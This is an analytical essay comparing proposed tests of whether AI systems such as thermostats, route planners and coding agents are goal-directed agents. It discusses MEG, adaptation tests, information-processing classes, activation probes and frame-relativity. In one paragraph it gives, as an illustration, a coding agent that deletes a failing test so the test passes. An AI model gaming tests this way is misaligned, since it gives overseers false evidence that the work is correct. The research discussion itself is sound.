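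Some accept that a thermostat can count as goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues report that Dennett calls it the simplest artifact that can sustain an intentional stance. MacDermott and colleagues regard the ability to pursue goals as one critical aspect of agency, so a thermostat could have that aspect and lack the rest. Other people think the word "agency" has been stretched too far. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that AI researchers have applied it to thermostats and that a biologist has applied it even to memories, such as a traumatic one that persists despite attempts to suppress it. The paper reserves "agency" for a richer, deliberative kind and treats the thermostat as agent-like only in a broad, metaphorical sense.

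### Missing cheese, a stone and a black hole

In several of Rajcic and Søgaard's variations on the mouse and its cheese, the system cannot affect the goal, so MEG's theorem on causal influence gives a score of zero. Their maze without cheese is another case of the zero-reward result. It is a good objection to any test based only on whether behaviour is optimal, because every route is equally good, but a weak objection to MEG, because a tie at zero means only that the maze provides no evidence about what mice want.

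Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the theorem may already cover their example of a stone that craves cheese. It does if the assessor lists the right options, because the stone has only one option and so scores log 1, which is zero. With the wrong options, Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is, can get the maximum score. If an assessor's model lets the lectern move in four directions or stay put, it chooses the single best of five options every time and scores the maximum of log 5, or 1.61, per decision.

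One way to exclude lecterns is to count only the options a thing really has, meaning what it can do. But in a strict sense, a thermostat at 17 °C can't leave the boiler off, because its metal strip has already closed the contact, and a deterministic program can't depart from its code. "Can" must therefore mean something looser, for instance that the system does different things in different situations. On that reading, a lectern has one option because it never moves, while a thermostat has two because it turns the boiler on or off depending on the temperature, so it can still count as goal-directed.

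The mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes also scores zero, although the theorem may not strictly apply. It requires a causal diagram with no path from the decision to the utility, and an assessor might reasonably draw such a path because the mouse's move affects how it arrives. But if the assessor adds the direction of entry to the target variables, a mouse that always enters from the left gets the maximum score for the goal of doing so. Presumably no mouse wants that, so a more detailed target can easily create an apparent goal.

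### Which goal, exactly?

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity concerns this kind of detail and is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of the cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under a certain number of minutes. In general, a goal consists of a list of conditions, and one can always add another condition that the behaviour so far satisfies.

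The theorem on causal influence does not help here, because the mouse affects all of these outcomes. If eating the cheese always ends the mouse's hunger and nothing else does, utility functions for cheese and for a full stomach give the same values in every case. Their MEG scores are therefore equal, and an observer cannot tell the two goals apart by watching the mouse only in the original maze.

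Changing the maze might show which goal the mouse has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece of cheese, or go for cheese that it could only eat later, and an experiment could test each question. The same approach works on machines. If someone puts a hot lamp beside a thermostat, the boiler stays off while the room gets cold, so the thermostat regulates the temperature of its own sensor. A coding agent that makes a failing test pass may be aiming at correct code or merely at a pass. If it also has permission to delete the test, these two goals can lead to different actions.

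Experiments of this kind can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, which Arghal and colleagues list. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments. The agent must maximise its utility perfectly and carry the same goal into every environment without error. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. In practice, experiments narrow down the possible goals without reducing them to one. That is enough for many purposes. For example, a developer who learns that an agent deletes tests doesn't need to know whether it prefers to delete them quickly.

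The last case has two mice that respond to each other, which puts a loop in the causal diagram. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine one mouse seeing the second move away from the cheese and having to work out whether the second mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The theorem doesn't apply, because both mice affect the outcome, but the difficulty starts earlier, in building a model to apply it to.

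Some of the loop comes from how the case is described. Real animals react to what the other has just done, so an assessor can divide time into short steps, draw arrows only forward in time, and calculate MEG as usual by treating one mouse as part of the other's environment. But this holds the second mouse's policy fixed while the calculation considers different policies for the first, and a clever rival would adapt. The score therefore measures how well a goal predicts one mouse's behaviour against this particular opponent, which is narrower than whether the mouse wants cheese. The same issue arises even with simple controllers, such as a heater set to 20 °C and an air conditioner set to 18 °C in the same room.

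Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. The cases about missing influence don't support such a broad conclusion, because MEG gives a reasonable answer to each once the model is correct. Granularity and interaction support it better.

### Which remedies exclude the thermostat?

Researchers have proposed four main ways to stop trivial or mistaken goals from counting. All four exclude the stone in some way, but the thermostat is much harder to exclude.

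| Remedy | Does it exclude the stone? | Does it exclude the thermostat? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system's own actions out of the target variables | yes, since the stone affects nothing else | no |
| Penalise complex utility functions | yes, since "stay put" is a simpler description | only if the penalty is heavy |
| Separate capability from effort | it gets no score | no, it gets full marks |
| Require success across varied conditions | yes | only if the conditions change what its actions do |

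MacDermott and colleagues recommend the first remedy in the table. If the target variables describe the system's surroundings rather than its own actions, Shah's function is ruled out, and a robot whose twitching changes nothing around it scores zero. The thermostat's score stays the same because its target variable already describes the room. This remedy also has a drawback, since some goals do concern one's own actions. A dancer wants to perform certain steps, and a measure that ignored the steps might find no goal.

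MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as the alternative. The penalty excludes the agent with the random list of actions, because a utility function that rewards exactly those actions has to contain the whole list. This fits Shah's view that an agent maximising an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. But the penalty alone does not exclude the twitching robot, whose utility function is just "twitch", or the thermostat.

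To rule out the thermostat, one has to compare its goal with its rule and penalize goals more heavily. If the thermostat's goal and rule each take 20 bits to describe, equal penalties give a probability of one half that it is an agent. Doubling the penalty on utility functions, as Orseau and colleagues suggested, lowers that to about one in a million if the rule's penalty stays the same. The change would hardly affect the network that proposes AlphaGo's moves, because its goal is much shorter to describe than its rule. A heavy penalty therefore separates the two systems in the way most people want, and for a defensible reason, since assuming a goal saves an observer a great deal of description for AlphaGo and none for the thermostat. But nothing about the thermostat determines how heavy the penalty should be.

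Separating capability from effort, as Everitt and colleagues did, has the opposite effect, because a thermostat always uses all the ability it has. Even a poor one that lets the room drift by two degrees scores 1 if its parts allow nothing better. The remedy is useful for comparing language models, but it can only detect unused ability, so it reveals little about a machine like this.

The remaining requirement is success under varied conditions. A stone that happens to lie beside the cheese does badly here, because it loses the cheese as soon as someone moves the cheese a metre away. The thermostat does much better, because it brings the room back to 20 °C in winter and in spring, after someone opens a window, and from any starting temperature its boiler can handle. By this standard, it is more robust than many language-model agents.

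Psychologists use a more demanding variation. Everitt and colleagues explain that psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habits and reflexes, which are relatively insensitive to the value of the goal. In one kind of test, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive. An animal acting from habit keeps pressing. The thermostat's result is ambiguous. It responds at once when someone turns the dial down to 15 °C, which looks like sensitivity to the goal, but it will also heat an empty house for a month, although the warmth has no value to anyone.

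The difference between a thermostat and a goal-directed agent is clearest when the effect of the thermostat's switch changes. If an electrician connects the switch to an air conditioner by mistake, the thermostat will turn on the cooling in a cold room and keep it on. A person at the same switch would soon notice and do the opposite. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions could help distinguish true goals from spurious ones that only fit the usual conditions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on adaptation to such changes.

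## Do tests of adaptation or of internal structure draw the line better?

*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The idea draws on Dennett's view that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to maximize profit, so it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe may stop the water completely, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

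Behavioural measures use only what a system actually does, so they can count a lucky fit like the rock's as the pursuit of a goal. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a system with a single choice between two options provides almost no evidence for a method like Orseau and colleagues', because no goal could make its behaviour shorter to describe. A test of adaptation can still work on such a system.

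### How the test works

Kenton and colleagues explain the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

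*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, these two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese and has learned of the change will go left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25.

The causal model has three ordinary variables for what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice *D*, its position *X*, and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for *X* is the slipperiness *p*, the mechanism for *U* is the cheese's usual location *q*, and the mechanism for *D* is the mouse's policy. An ordinary intervention might push the mouse to the left once. A mechanism intervention changes *p* or *q* over many trials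 so that the mouse can learn about the change, and the experimenter then checks whether the mouse's policy has changed.

The discovery procedure has three main steps:

1. Find out what responds to what. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one of them and sees whether the other responds. If it does, the experimenter draws an arrow between them. For the mouse, this gives arrows from both *p* and *q* to the policy.
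2. Cut off the effects of the choice. The experimenter moves the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, and lets it learn that this is happening. If the policy stops responding to *p* and *q*, the mouse had been responding to them because of what its choice would bring about.
3. Cut off the effects of each outcome. If the mouse gets cheese at random wherever it ends up, it has no more reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model to cut off, so it counts as the goal.

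The procedure then labels *D* as a decision and *U* as a utility. The experimenter does not need to know beforehand which variable is the decision or what the goal is. The procedure finds no agents in a simple chain of physical causes, where no mechanism responds to any other.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best policy after every change and never switch between equally good ones, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between the variables. They also assume that only decisions respond to changes in the way just described, which rules out false positives. Without the stronger assumptions, the procedure can label something a decision when it is not. When a person and a robot share one goal, it also wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton, Kumar and Farquhar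 (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, describe the procedure as working for a given set of variables "and under certain assumptions".

*Discovering Agents* works out its examples on diagrams, not on running machines. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the researchers wrote that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. For this researcher, the main value is that the experiment could be run in principle, "thereby grounding our thinking".

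### The thermostat and its designer

The thermostat that an electrician has wired to an air conditioner fails the test. Its sensor registers that the room gets colder whenever the switch is on, but the thermostat cannot use that information to change its rule.

Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict when they assess the thermostat together with the process that created it. If its makers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on in warm weather, so the combined system counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

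But if the test includes the maker, almost everything made for a purpose passes. A rubber plug that a plumber has cut to fit a pipe blocks it no better than the rock does, but the plumber would have cut a bigger plug for a wider pipe, so the plug and the plumber together pass. The payroll program and its programmer pass in the same way. Since the plumber and the programmer would each pass alone, we learn very little about the plug or the program from these results.

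A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The researcher replied that a reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. They also mentioned half-developed thoughts about "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. This concept is closer to what most people want from the distinction between agents and tools.

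Neural networks raise the same issue. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from rewards, and developers usually stop the learning before release. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy. The network that proposes AlphaGo's moves, for example, would fail the adaptation test, because it would keep proposing moves that gain territory even if the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won. Orseau and colleagues considered the same network better described as an agent. Both results can be correct, since their method concerns the network's play under the usual rules and the adaptation test concerns what it would do under others. But the adaptation test is awkward for someone worried about safety, because a frozen policy can pursue an outcome very competently in familiar conditions and still not count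 as an agent.

### A coding agent with fixed weights

A coding agent's language model is frozen too, but its behaviour can change during a run. If a fault in the scaffold makes the function for replacing text in a file add the new text without removing the old, a coding agent that reads the file back will probably notice both versions, delete the old lines and check its later edits more carefully. The model's weights haven't changed, but its context, the text it receives at each step, now includes a record of what went wrong.

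Whether this is a change of policy depends on what counts as one trial. In the mouse experiment, the mouse changes its policy between trials based on what it has learned. If each command is a trial, the coding agent does the same and passes. If a trial is a whole run, a coding agent without stored memory starts every trial with the same weights and an empty record, so it makes the same mistake each time and fails. Roman Leventov similarly objected on LessWrong that the procedure treats policies as fixed within a trial, although a reflective agent can change its policy after a single event.

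The experimenter could also just use the request to describe the fault. Kenton and colleagues think that people pass the test reliably partly because it is easy to tell them, in ordinary language, that their actions now have different consequences. It is also easy to tell a language model this. Miehling and colleagues, whose definition of agency builds on this one, count a language model's use of its context as adaptation, though of a more limited kind than changing its own parameters.

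If the context counts, however, a simple thermostat can also pass the test. Suppose an engineer gives a thermostat an extra rule to reverse the switch if the room has been moving away from the target for ten minutes. After the rewiring, this thermostat cools a cold room for ten minutes and then corrects itself. Its program is as fixed as the language model's weights, and its behaviour changes because of a stored record of recent temperatures. If the coding agent passes because of its context, this thermostat should pass because of its record. The coding agent differs in degree, because it can cope with far more kinds of change.

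### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, start from how a system transforms its input. They argue that behaviour alone can mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They sort systems into three classes, where *I* is the input, *R* is the output (the response), *t* is the time and ε is random noise:

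- Class I systems are reactive: *R*(*t*) = α(*t*) *I*(*t*) + ε(*t*). The output is the input multiplied by a factor α, which may drift over time but never depends on the input. Apart from the noise, anyone who knows α can work out the input from the output. An electrical resistor is an example.
- Class II systems are stateful: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*). The operation *T* may filter the input, compare it with a threshold or combine it with a memory of earlier inputs, so the input may be impossible to recover. But *T* itself stays the same.
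- Class III systems modify themselves: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + ε*ₜ* and *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ). After each output, a rule *G* changes the operation that the system will apply to its next input. Kagan and colleagues give networks of living neurons and recurrent neural networks as examples.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

To show that the classes can be measured, they simulated one device from each. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has already received. The Class III device was a memristor that also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. When they plotted output against input for a signal that rose and fell, the plain memristor traced the same loop in every cycle, which is a sign of memory. The adjusting memristor's loop gradually shifted as its sensitivity changed.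 Its response delay also grew, while the plain memristor's delay stayed constant and the Class I device had none.

The paper's intended example of a Class I device is a thermostat, but it puts "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control means switching something fully on or fully off. A thermostat also does not fit the Class I equation. It turns the boiler on at both 12 °C and 17 °C, so nobody can recover the temperature from the state of the boiler, and Kagan and colleagues list comparison with a threshold among the things a Class II operation can do. The switch in the simulation is a timer, because it flips on a fixed timetable regardless of the input.

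Considering memory does not seem to preserve the distinction. A thermostat that switches on below 19.5 °C and off above 20.5 °C needs to keep track of its state, because what it does at 20 °C depends on whether the boiler was already running. A thermostat with a single threshold doesn't need to do this, but it still destroys information about the temperature, so both kinds seem to belong in Class II. Either way, an ordinary thermostat falls short of Class III, so the conclusion that it is not an agent still holds.

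Class III has its own weakness because the equations do not require a system to change for the better. *G* depends on what the system did, not on whether that achieved anything. Suppose a thermostat's contacts corrode a little with every spark, gradually making it less sensitive. Each output changes how it will respond to the next input, which fits the equations, but the thermostat is only wearing out. Kagan and colleagues can reply that they offered a necessary condition, so it does not matter if some non-agents meet it. The adaptation test is more demanding here because it requires the policy to change in response to what the action brings about.

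A language model with fixed weights could belong in either of the upper two classes. If *F* is the model and *c*ₜ is its context, its output for input *I*ₜ is *R*ₜ = *F*(*c*ₜ, *I*ₜ), and the scaffold then adds both input and output to the context. *F* never changes, which suggests Class II. But one can also treat *F* and the context together as the operation *T*ₜ, which changes after every output and so suggests Class III.

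Kagan and colleagues' examples support placing a language model in either Class II or Class III. They put the plain memristor in Class II because its governing parameters are fixed, even though its internal state changes how it responds. By that reasoning, a language model is also in Class II. But a recurrent neural network also has fixed parameters after training, and carries information forward only in its internal state. If it still belongs in Class III then, so does a language model with a growing context. If it belongs there only during training, the classification depends on whether the assessor includes training, as it did for Kenton and colleagues.

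### Can a classifier find a goal inside a network?

Other researchers look for signs of goals in the network itself, either in its weights or in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the activations.

Xu and Rivera tried this with Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They reasoned that a system that is rarely rewarded has to look further ahead, so they trained versions of the model on school-level maths problems with different amounts of feedback. The dense version got feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and the sparse versions on only one random token or on ten. They then trained a classifier to tell dense from sparse versions by their activations. Tested on models trained on a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked the one-token version as the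 most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token version and then the dense one. They report an accuracy above 70%. The classifier also labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that learns from people's preferences between answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

The classifier evidently detected something about training, but probably not goal-directedness. If one token is chosen at random to receive feedback, every position receives feedback over many examples, so on average the model learns from the same signal as in the dense version, with more noise. Nothing in that signal rewards looking further ahead. All the models also started from Llama-2-7B, and Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up quirks of their training process.

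Xu and Rivera ran a more direct check on a simulated taxi. They used classifiers that examined the taxi's policy, a table with one action for each of 500 situations. When they changed 70 to 80 of these actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the classifiers rated the broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, such as how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

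Rajcic and Søgaard found no sign of a network's goal in its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups and were easy enough that training was certain to succeed. They then used a second classifier to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, though they concede that the result may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

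That concession matters, because the information must be there in some form. A network's weights determine everything it does, so running each network on points from both tasks would often reveal which one it had learned. Reading the task from a raw list of weights is harder. If a network has a hidden layer of ten units, for instance, the units can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways without changing what the network does, and every arrangement gives a different list. The result is good evidence that simple classifiers cannot read a task from raw weights, but little evidence about activations or larger models. It is also doubtful that sorting points counts as a goal.

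### Two objections to looking inside

Rajcic and Søgaard also have two objections that do not depend on this experiment. The first is that different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways, and even a single system may contain several mechanisms that serve it. A probe that detects the goal of getting cheese in one mouse might miss it in another.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a universal goal detector, but a less serious one for researchers who build a probe for one model and use it only on that model. A general test can also work on systems that are built differently, as long as it tests what their parts do. Brass wheels and silicon chips can both keep time, and someone can confirm this by speeding them up and checking what happens to the display. Similarly, in a structural test of agency, researchers would have to find the part that carries information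 about the target, change it, and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

The other objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that gets cheese by searching for anything yellow may have no representation of cheese, and an astronaut heading for the Evening Star may not know that they are going to Venus. Complete knowledge of either brain would not identify the destination, because it also depends on what is yellow and what is shining in the evening sky.

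The objection is right about the content of goals. A coding agent may use the same weights to fix a bug for one user and write a letter for another. Searching those weights for the goal of fixing that bug would be futile, because the goal comes from the request and what it involves depends on the files. Internal structure is still relevant, though. The mouse must have some mechanism that registers yellow and steers toward it, and finding that mechanism would help show that the mouse is pursuing something, even if it left open how to describe what the mouse is pursuing.

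### Reading a map and a plan

Arghal and colleagues scored GPT-OSS-20B's moves through mazes and also tested whether its activations contained a map of the maze and a plan for crossing it, rather than looking for a general marker of goals. They recorded activations at three depths in the model, both just before it began to reason about a move and just after it finished.

For the map, they trained a probe to predict, from the activations and a square's coordinates, whether that square was open, a wall, the goal or the model's own position (or padding, for mazes smaller than the largest size). Repeating this for every square produced a map. A small neural network probe got about 70% of squares right overall, and 75.7% in 11 by 11 mazes. A linear probe got only 39.1% in mazes of that size, so the model seems to store the information in a complicated form. The probe nearly always marked the goal's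 true square as the goal, but often marked neighbouring squares too. Its single best guess at the goal's position was still less than two steps off on average, even in 15 by 15 mazes.

Arghal and colleagues used these maps to check whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its mistaken picture of the maze. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% were right on the decoded map, ranging from 88.4% in mazes with few walls to 37.4% in those with the most. They infer that many errors came from a poor map, not from a failure to pursue the goal, which they could not have learned from a behavioural score.

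The inference is plausible, but some of the errors in the map must come from the probe. Averaged over the maze sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal in the real maze, so the moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map that supposedly guided them. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking only the single most likely square for the model and for the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real maze. But allowing more candidates also makes a chance match more likely.

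To read the model's plan, Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder on 3,000 journeys to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. Using activations from after the reasoning, the best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it. Longer plans were easier to read from the activations before the reasoning. With those, the decoder got the next five moves exactly right in 7.3% of cases, about 75 times the rate for picking directions at random. Random picking is a weak comparison, because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction for several squares, but the result suggests that the activations contain at least a rough plan. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell after the reasoning, from about 75% to 60%. They suggest that the model's focus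 had narrowed to its next move.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test for use, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze in which they had moved the goal or the model. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, and only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The places where researchers can read the map are therefore not necessarily where it affects the model's moves.

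Even proof that GPT-OSS-20B had a map and a plan would not show that it is an agent rather than a tool. A route planner is a tool, yet its map is far more accurate than the model's, and it stores its complete plan in a form anyone can read.

### Which test cases pass?

The table applies these approaches to the six test cases. The last column shows whether each system represents both a target and the effects of possible actions, roughly what Arghal and colleagues looked for.

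| System | Adapts by itself | Adapts with its maker or training included | Class III | Represents a target and the effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | yes | no | target only |
| Payroll program | no | yes | no | no |
| Backup script | no | yes | no | no |
| Route planner | no, unless a map update counts | yes | no | yes |
| Workflow | hardly, since its steps are fixed | yes | only if context counts | perhaps, within a step |
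| Coding agent | yes, if context counts | yes | only if context counts | probably, judging by the maze results |

Everything passes in the second column, so it can't separate agents from tools. The first column comes closest to ordinary usage, and it excludes the thermostat for a better reason than the definitions that require a language model. It also excludes the route planner, which was the hardest case for the idea that agents choose their own means. The planner's action is to display a route, and it would keep displaying the same routes even if drivers began doing the opposite of what it displayed.

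Miehling and colleagues combine the first and last columns. They require a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. In their assessment, a thermostat neither represents outcomes nor adapts, while a language model does both in a basic form. These requirements separate the clear cases well, but the thermostat that learns to reverse its switch is still hard to exclude. It has an objective, it adapts, and its record of whether the switch heats or cools the room is a very small model of what its actions do. To exclude it, one would have to specify how much more a system must represent or how many kinds of change it must adapt to.

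## Does being an agent depend on how the system is described?

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning the set of choices an assessor has to make before measuring. For example, whether a thermostat that learns to reverse its switch passes a test of adaptation depends on how much adaptation the assessor requires. Different choices can change whether a system counts as an agent, even if the system itself stays the same.

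Abel and colleagues start from the account of agency in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), a paper for researchers in robotics and cognitive science. In their version of that account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions requires a prior choice.

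The boundary between a system and its surroundings can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. When the person uses it to feel for something, such as the edge of a kerb, the stick works like part of the body, but at other times it is just an object in the hand. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network could include every layer of the network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical result that the program's best policy can depend on which boundary one picks.

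A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. In a causal model, whether a system counts as the source of its behavior depends on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their own test, under which a thermostat is not an agent when modeled by itself but is one when the model also includes the thermostat's makers.

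One can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone can't rule these goals out, since every behaviour maximises a reward that is always zero. An assessor therefore needs another principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to. A policy that always gives the same action for the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy itself counts.

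Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because each condition for agency does, and they call the choices involved arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of a frame to later work.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but the supporting claims are narrower. Abel and colleagues claim that the boundary is open to choice for "nearly all" agents, and that what counts as adaptation is open to choice for "many" systems. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. Their argument also doesn't rule out systems that get the same verdict in every frame. A passenger can be moving north in one frame of reference and south in another, but there is no frame in which she is doing both. Similarly,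 a brick might fail at least one of the four conditions in every sensible frame, in which case it would not be an agent. Abel and colleagues could answer with a very permissive frame in which any goal and any change are enough. Their argument would then depend on whether that frame is as good as the others.

Even if agency is relative to a frame of reference, it need not be a matter of opinion. Velocity is relative in this way. If a passenger walks toward the front of a train at 1 metre per second while the train travels at 40, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the carriage and 41 relative to the track. Neither figure is more correct, but once people have agreed on a frame, anyone who measures her velocity should get the same answer. Anyone who knows the train's speed can also convert one figure into the other.

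The comparison is imperfect, because Abel and colleagues give no rule for converting a judgment about agency from one frame to another. They also don't say which facts stay the same across frames, though some clearly do. An ordinary thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, and keeps the same rule when someone reverses its wiring. Two assessors can agree on both facts and still disagree about whether the thermostat is "adaptive". Zadeh's remark suggests that "the thermostat is adaptive" is incomplete in the same way as "Anna is taller". The assessors can resolve their disagreement by saying that the thermostat adapts to temperature but not to rewiring.

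Comparisons between systems can also hold when the frame changes. Suppose one assessor counts any change in output as adaptation, a second counts only changes of approach in response to earlier results, and a third counts only changes to the underlying rule or weights. The thermostat passes the first test, the coding agent passes the first two, and neither passes the third. The assessors disagree about which systems are adaptive, but none ranks the thermostat above the coding agent. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a mathematical account of agents, makes its claims in this comparative form. Under its account, whether something is an agent depends on which features and time spans one chooses to study. The paper denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the choices help specify what is being studied, and it compares systems only under matching choices.

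### Levels of abstraction

The idea that agency depends on description is much older than Abel and colleagues' paper. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems. In the 2022 edition of their textbook, quoted in I2AI's teaching page *Environments & Agents*, they write that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when given "2 + 2 =", but that this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". On this view, calling something an agent can be more or less useful but is never false. Russell and Norvig place AI at the end of the spectrum where machines have significant computing resources and face nontrivial decisions.

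Franklin and Graesser accepted a milder kind of relativity. They wrote that whether a system is an agent depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Its status depends on a checkable fact about its surroundings, not on how someone describes it.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, made the choice of description part of the definition. A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer has chosen to take into account. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three criteria:

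- interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it may face, filled with coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. The operator removes the beads for Menace's moves if it loses and adds more beads of those colours if it draws or wins, so that after enough games Menace stops losing.

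Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees a system that responds to its opponent and makes its own choices but shows no sign of learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament also sees it improve, so at that level it meets all three criteria and is an agent. A third observer, who can see the beads and read the instructions, finds that the instructions never change. At this level the beads are just part of the machine's state, so Menace is not adaptable and not an agent.

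The second and third observers would agree on everything Menace does. They differ only in that the third counts the beads as part of the state, while the second treats their effect as a change in the rules. So although it seems odd that Menace should stop being an agent when someone opens the boxes, the third observer has not discovered that Menace doesn't learn. A coding agent's context can be described in either way too.

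People who use the three criteria therefore also need to state the level. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, adopts the criteria and argues that recent advances in AI are an "empirical demonstration" that AI agents meet them. The advances show that these systems behave adaptably when observed in use. Someone who looked at the fixed weights and treated everything else as state could accept the same evidence and still deny that the systems are adaptable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, uses the same levels to show how people and computers differ. It asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. If agency depends on the level, it would be strange for a designer's responsibility to end merely because customers can't see the code.

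### Can prediction select the frame?

Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for doing so. An assessor would then prefer the frame that best predicts or explains the system's behavior.

This principle deals with one version of the broken thermostat example. Suppose the boiler is stuck at a constant output that happens to keep the room at 20 °C in mild weather. If the thermostat had the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C, the boiler would produce more heat on a cold night. It doesn't, so describing the thermostat as having that goal is wrong. If instead only the dial has jammed, the thermostat still brings the room back to 20 °C whatever the weather. The description still predicts correctly, and it is unclear why the goal should be meaningless, since the thermostat works and only its setting can't be changed.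 The example seems to show that goals are arbitrary only because it doesn't specify what has broken.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) also uses prediction to decide when a group of agents counts as a single agent. It treats a group as an agent if we can predict the group's behaviour by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. One of its examples is the actor-critic method, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. One part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor aims for a high prediction, while the critic aims only for accurate predictions. The program as a whole aims for the reward itself, although neither part does.

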